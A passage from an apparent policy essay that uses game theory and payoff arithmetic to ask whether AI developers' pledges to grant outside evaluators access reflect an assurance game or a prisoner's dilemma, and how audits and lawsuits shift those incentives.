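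### An assurance game or cheap promises?

A developer's promise to adopt a measure if others do is weak evidence that it would, because almost any developer would make that promise. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer is sincere, meaning it would really adopt the measure if the others did. If 95% of sincere developers and 90% of insincere ones would make the promise, hearing it raises that chance only to 51%. If 80% of sincere developers but only 20% of insincere ones would give an evaluator full access, seeing a developer give that access raises the chance from 50% to 80%.

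Experiments on climate pledges also suggest caution. In the slides mentioned above, Barrett summarises a study with Dannenberg in which groups set targets, and their members made individual pledges and then contributed. Reviewing the pledges raised targets and pledges, but not contributions. Groups contributed less than they had pledged, though more than in the non-cooperative outcome.

A developer's behavior in different situations would be better evidence. The table shows what we would expect for a measure that every developer can observe.

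| The developer's position | Adopts alone | Adopts once all others have | Signs a binding agreement that covers everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure pays for itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assurance game | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | No | Yes |
| The measure costs more than it is worth | No | No | No |

We therefore can't tell from developers' support for binding rules whether they face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both, each developer gains from an agreement that holds everybody to the same terms. We could tell from the choice of a developer that has seen all its rivals adopt and is still free to refuse, but no developer is in that position yet.

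Anthropic gave METR broad access a month before OpenAI announced its terms. If Anthropic maintains that access while OpenAI offers less, embedded evaluators probably benefit Anthropic more than they burden it, perhaps by winning the trust of customers and regulators. A company that only matched the lowest contribution would cut METR's access to OpenAI's level. The arrangement also seems to allow unwelcome findings. NPR reports that a recent outside assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation. An insincere developer would be less likely to risk such findings.

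OpenAI's narrower terms are harder to interpret. OpenAI may see an advantage in giving less access than its rivals, or it may doubt that they will do as much. The terms could also reflect the cost of the measure itself, since Reuters reports that both companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to competitors. One proposed remedy is to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would lower c, but it would make it harder to check whether two developers had adopted the same measure to the same degree.

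One useful test would be to ask every developer whether it would accept the same written terms for access and publication if all the others did. A developer that refused would have to name the term it objected to. If it objected to letting evaluators see its training code, for example, stronger protection against leaks might be enough to win its agreement. If it accepted the terms but kept delaying after the others had let evaluators in, a high g would be the more likely explanation.

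### Legal duties

A law such as Illinois' audit requirement, which starts in 2028, can change these payoffs even if it never mentions the safety method. Suppose an audit accounts for 1 of the adoption cost of 3, and every developer has to pay for one anyway. The extra cost of adopting then falls from 3 to 2. A developer that refuses the rest of the method gets 8 − 1 = 7, the same as if it adopted, so full adoption is an equilibrium again, though a weak one.

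Lawsuits reduce g, the gain from refusing, less predictably. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If refusing a method adds 10 percentage points to a developer's chance of losing a case that would cost it 20, g falls from 8 to 6. Only the added risk counts, because a developer that adopted the method can also be sued after an incident.

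Neither kind of law has much effect on a developer outside its jurisdiction. Suppose the law makes four of the five producers adopt, while the fifth is abroad and still has a g of 8. The fifth will refuse, and under the pure weakest-link rule the other four will each lose 3. If the four could verify its adoption, they would be better off paying it slightly more than 1 to adopt.
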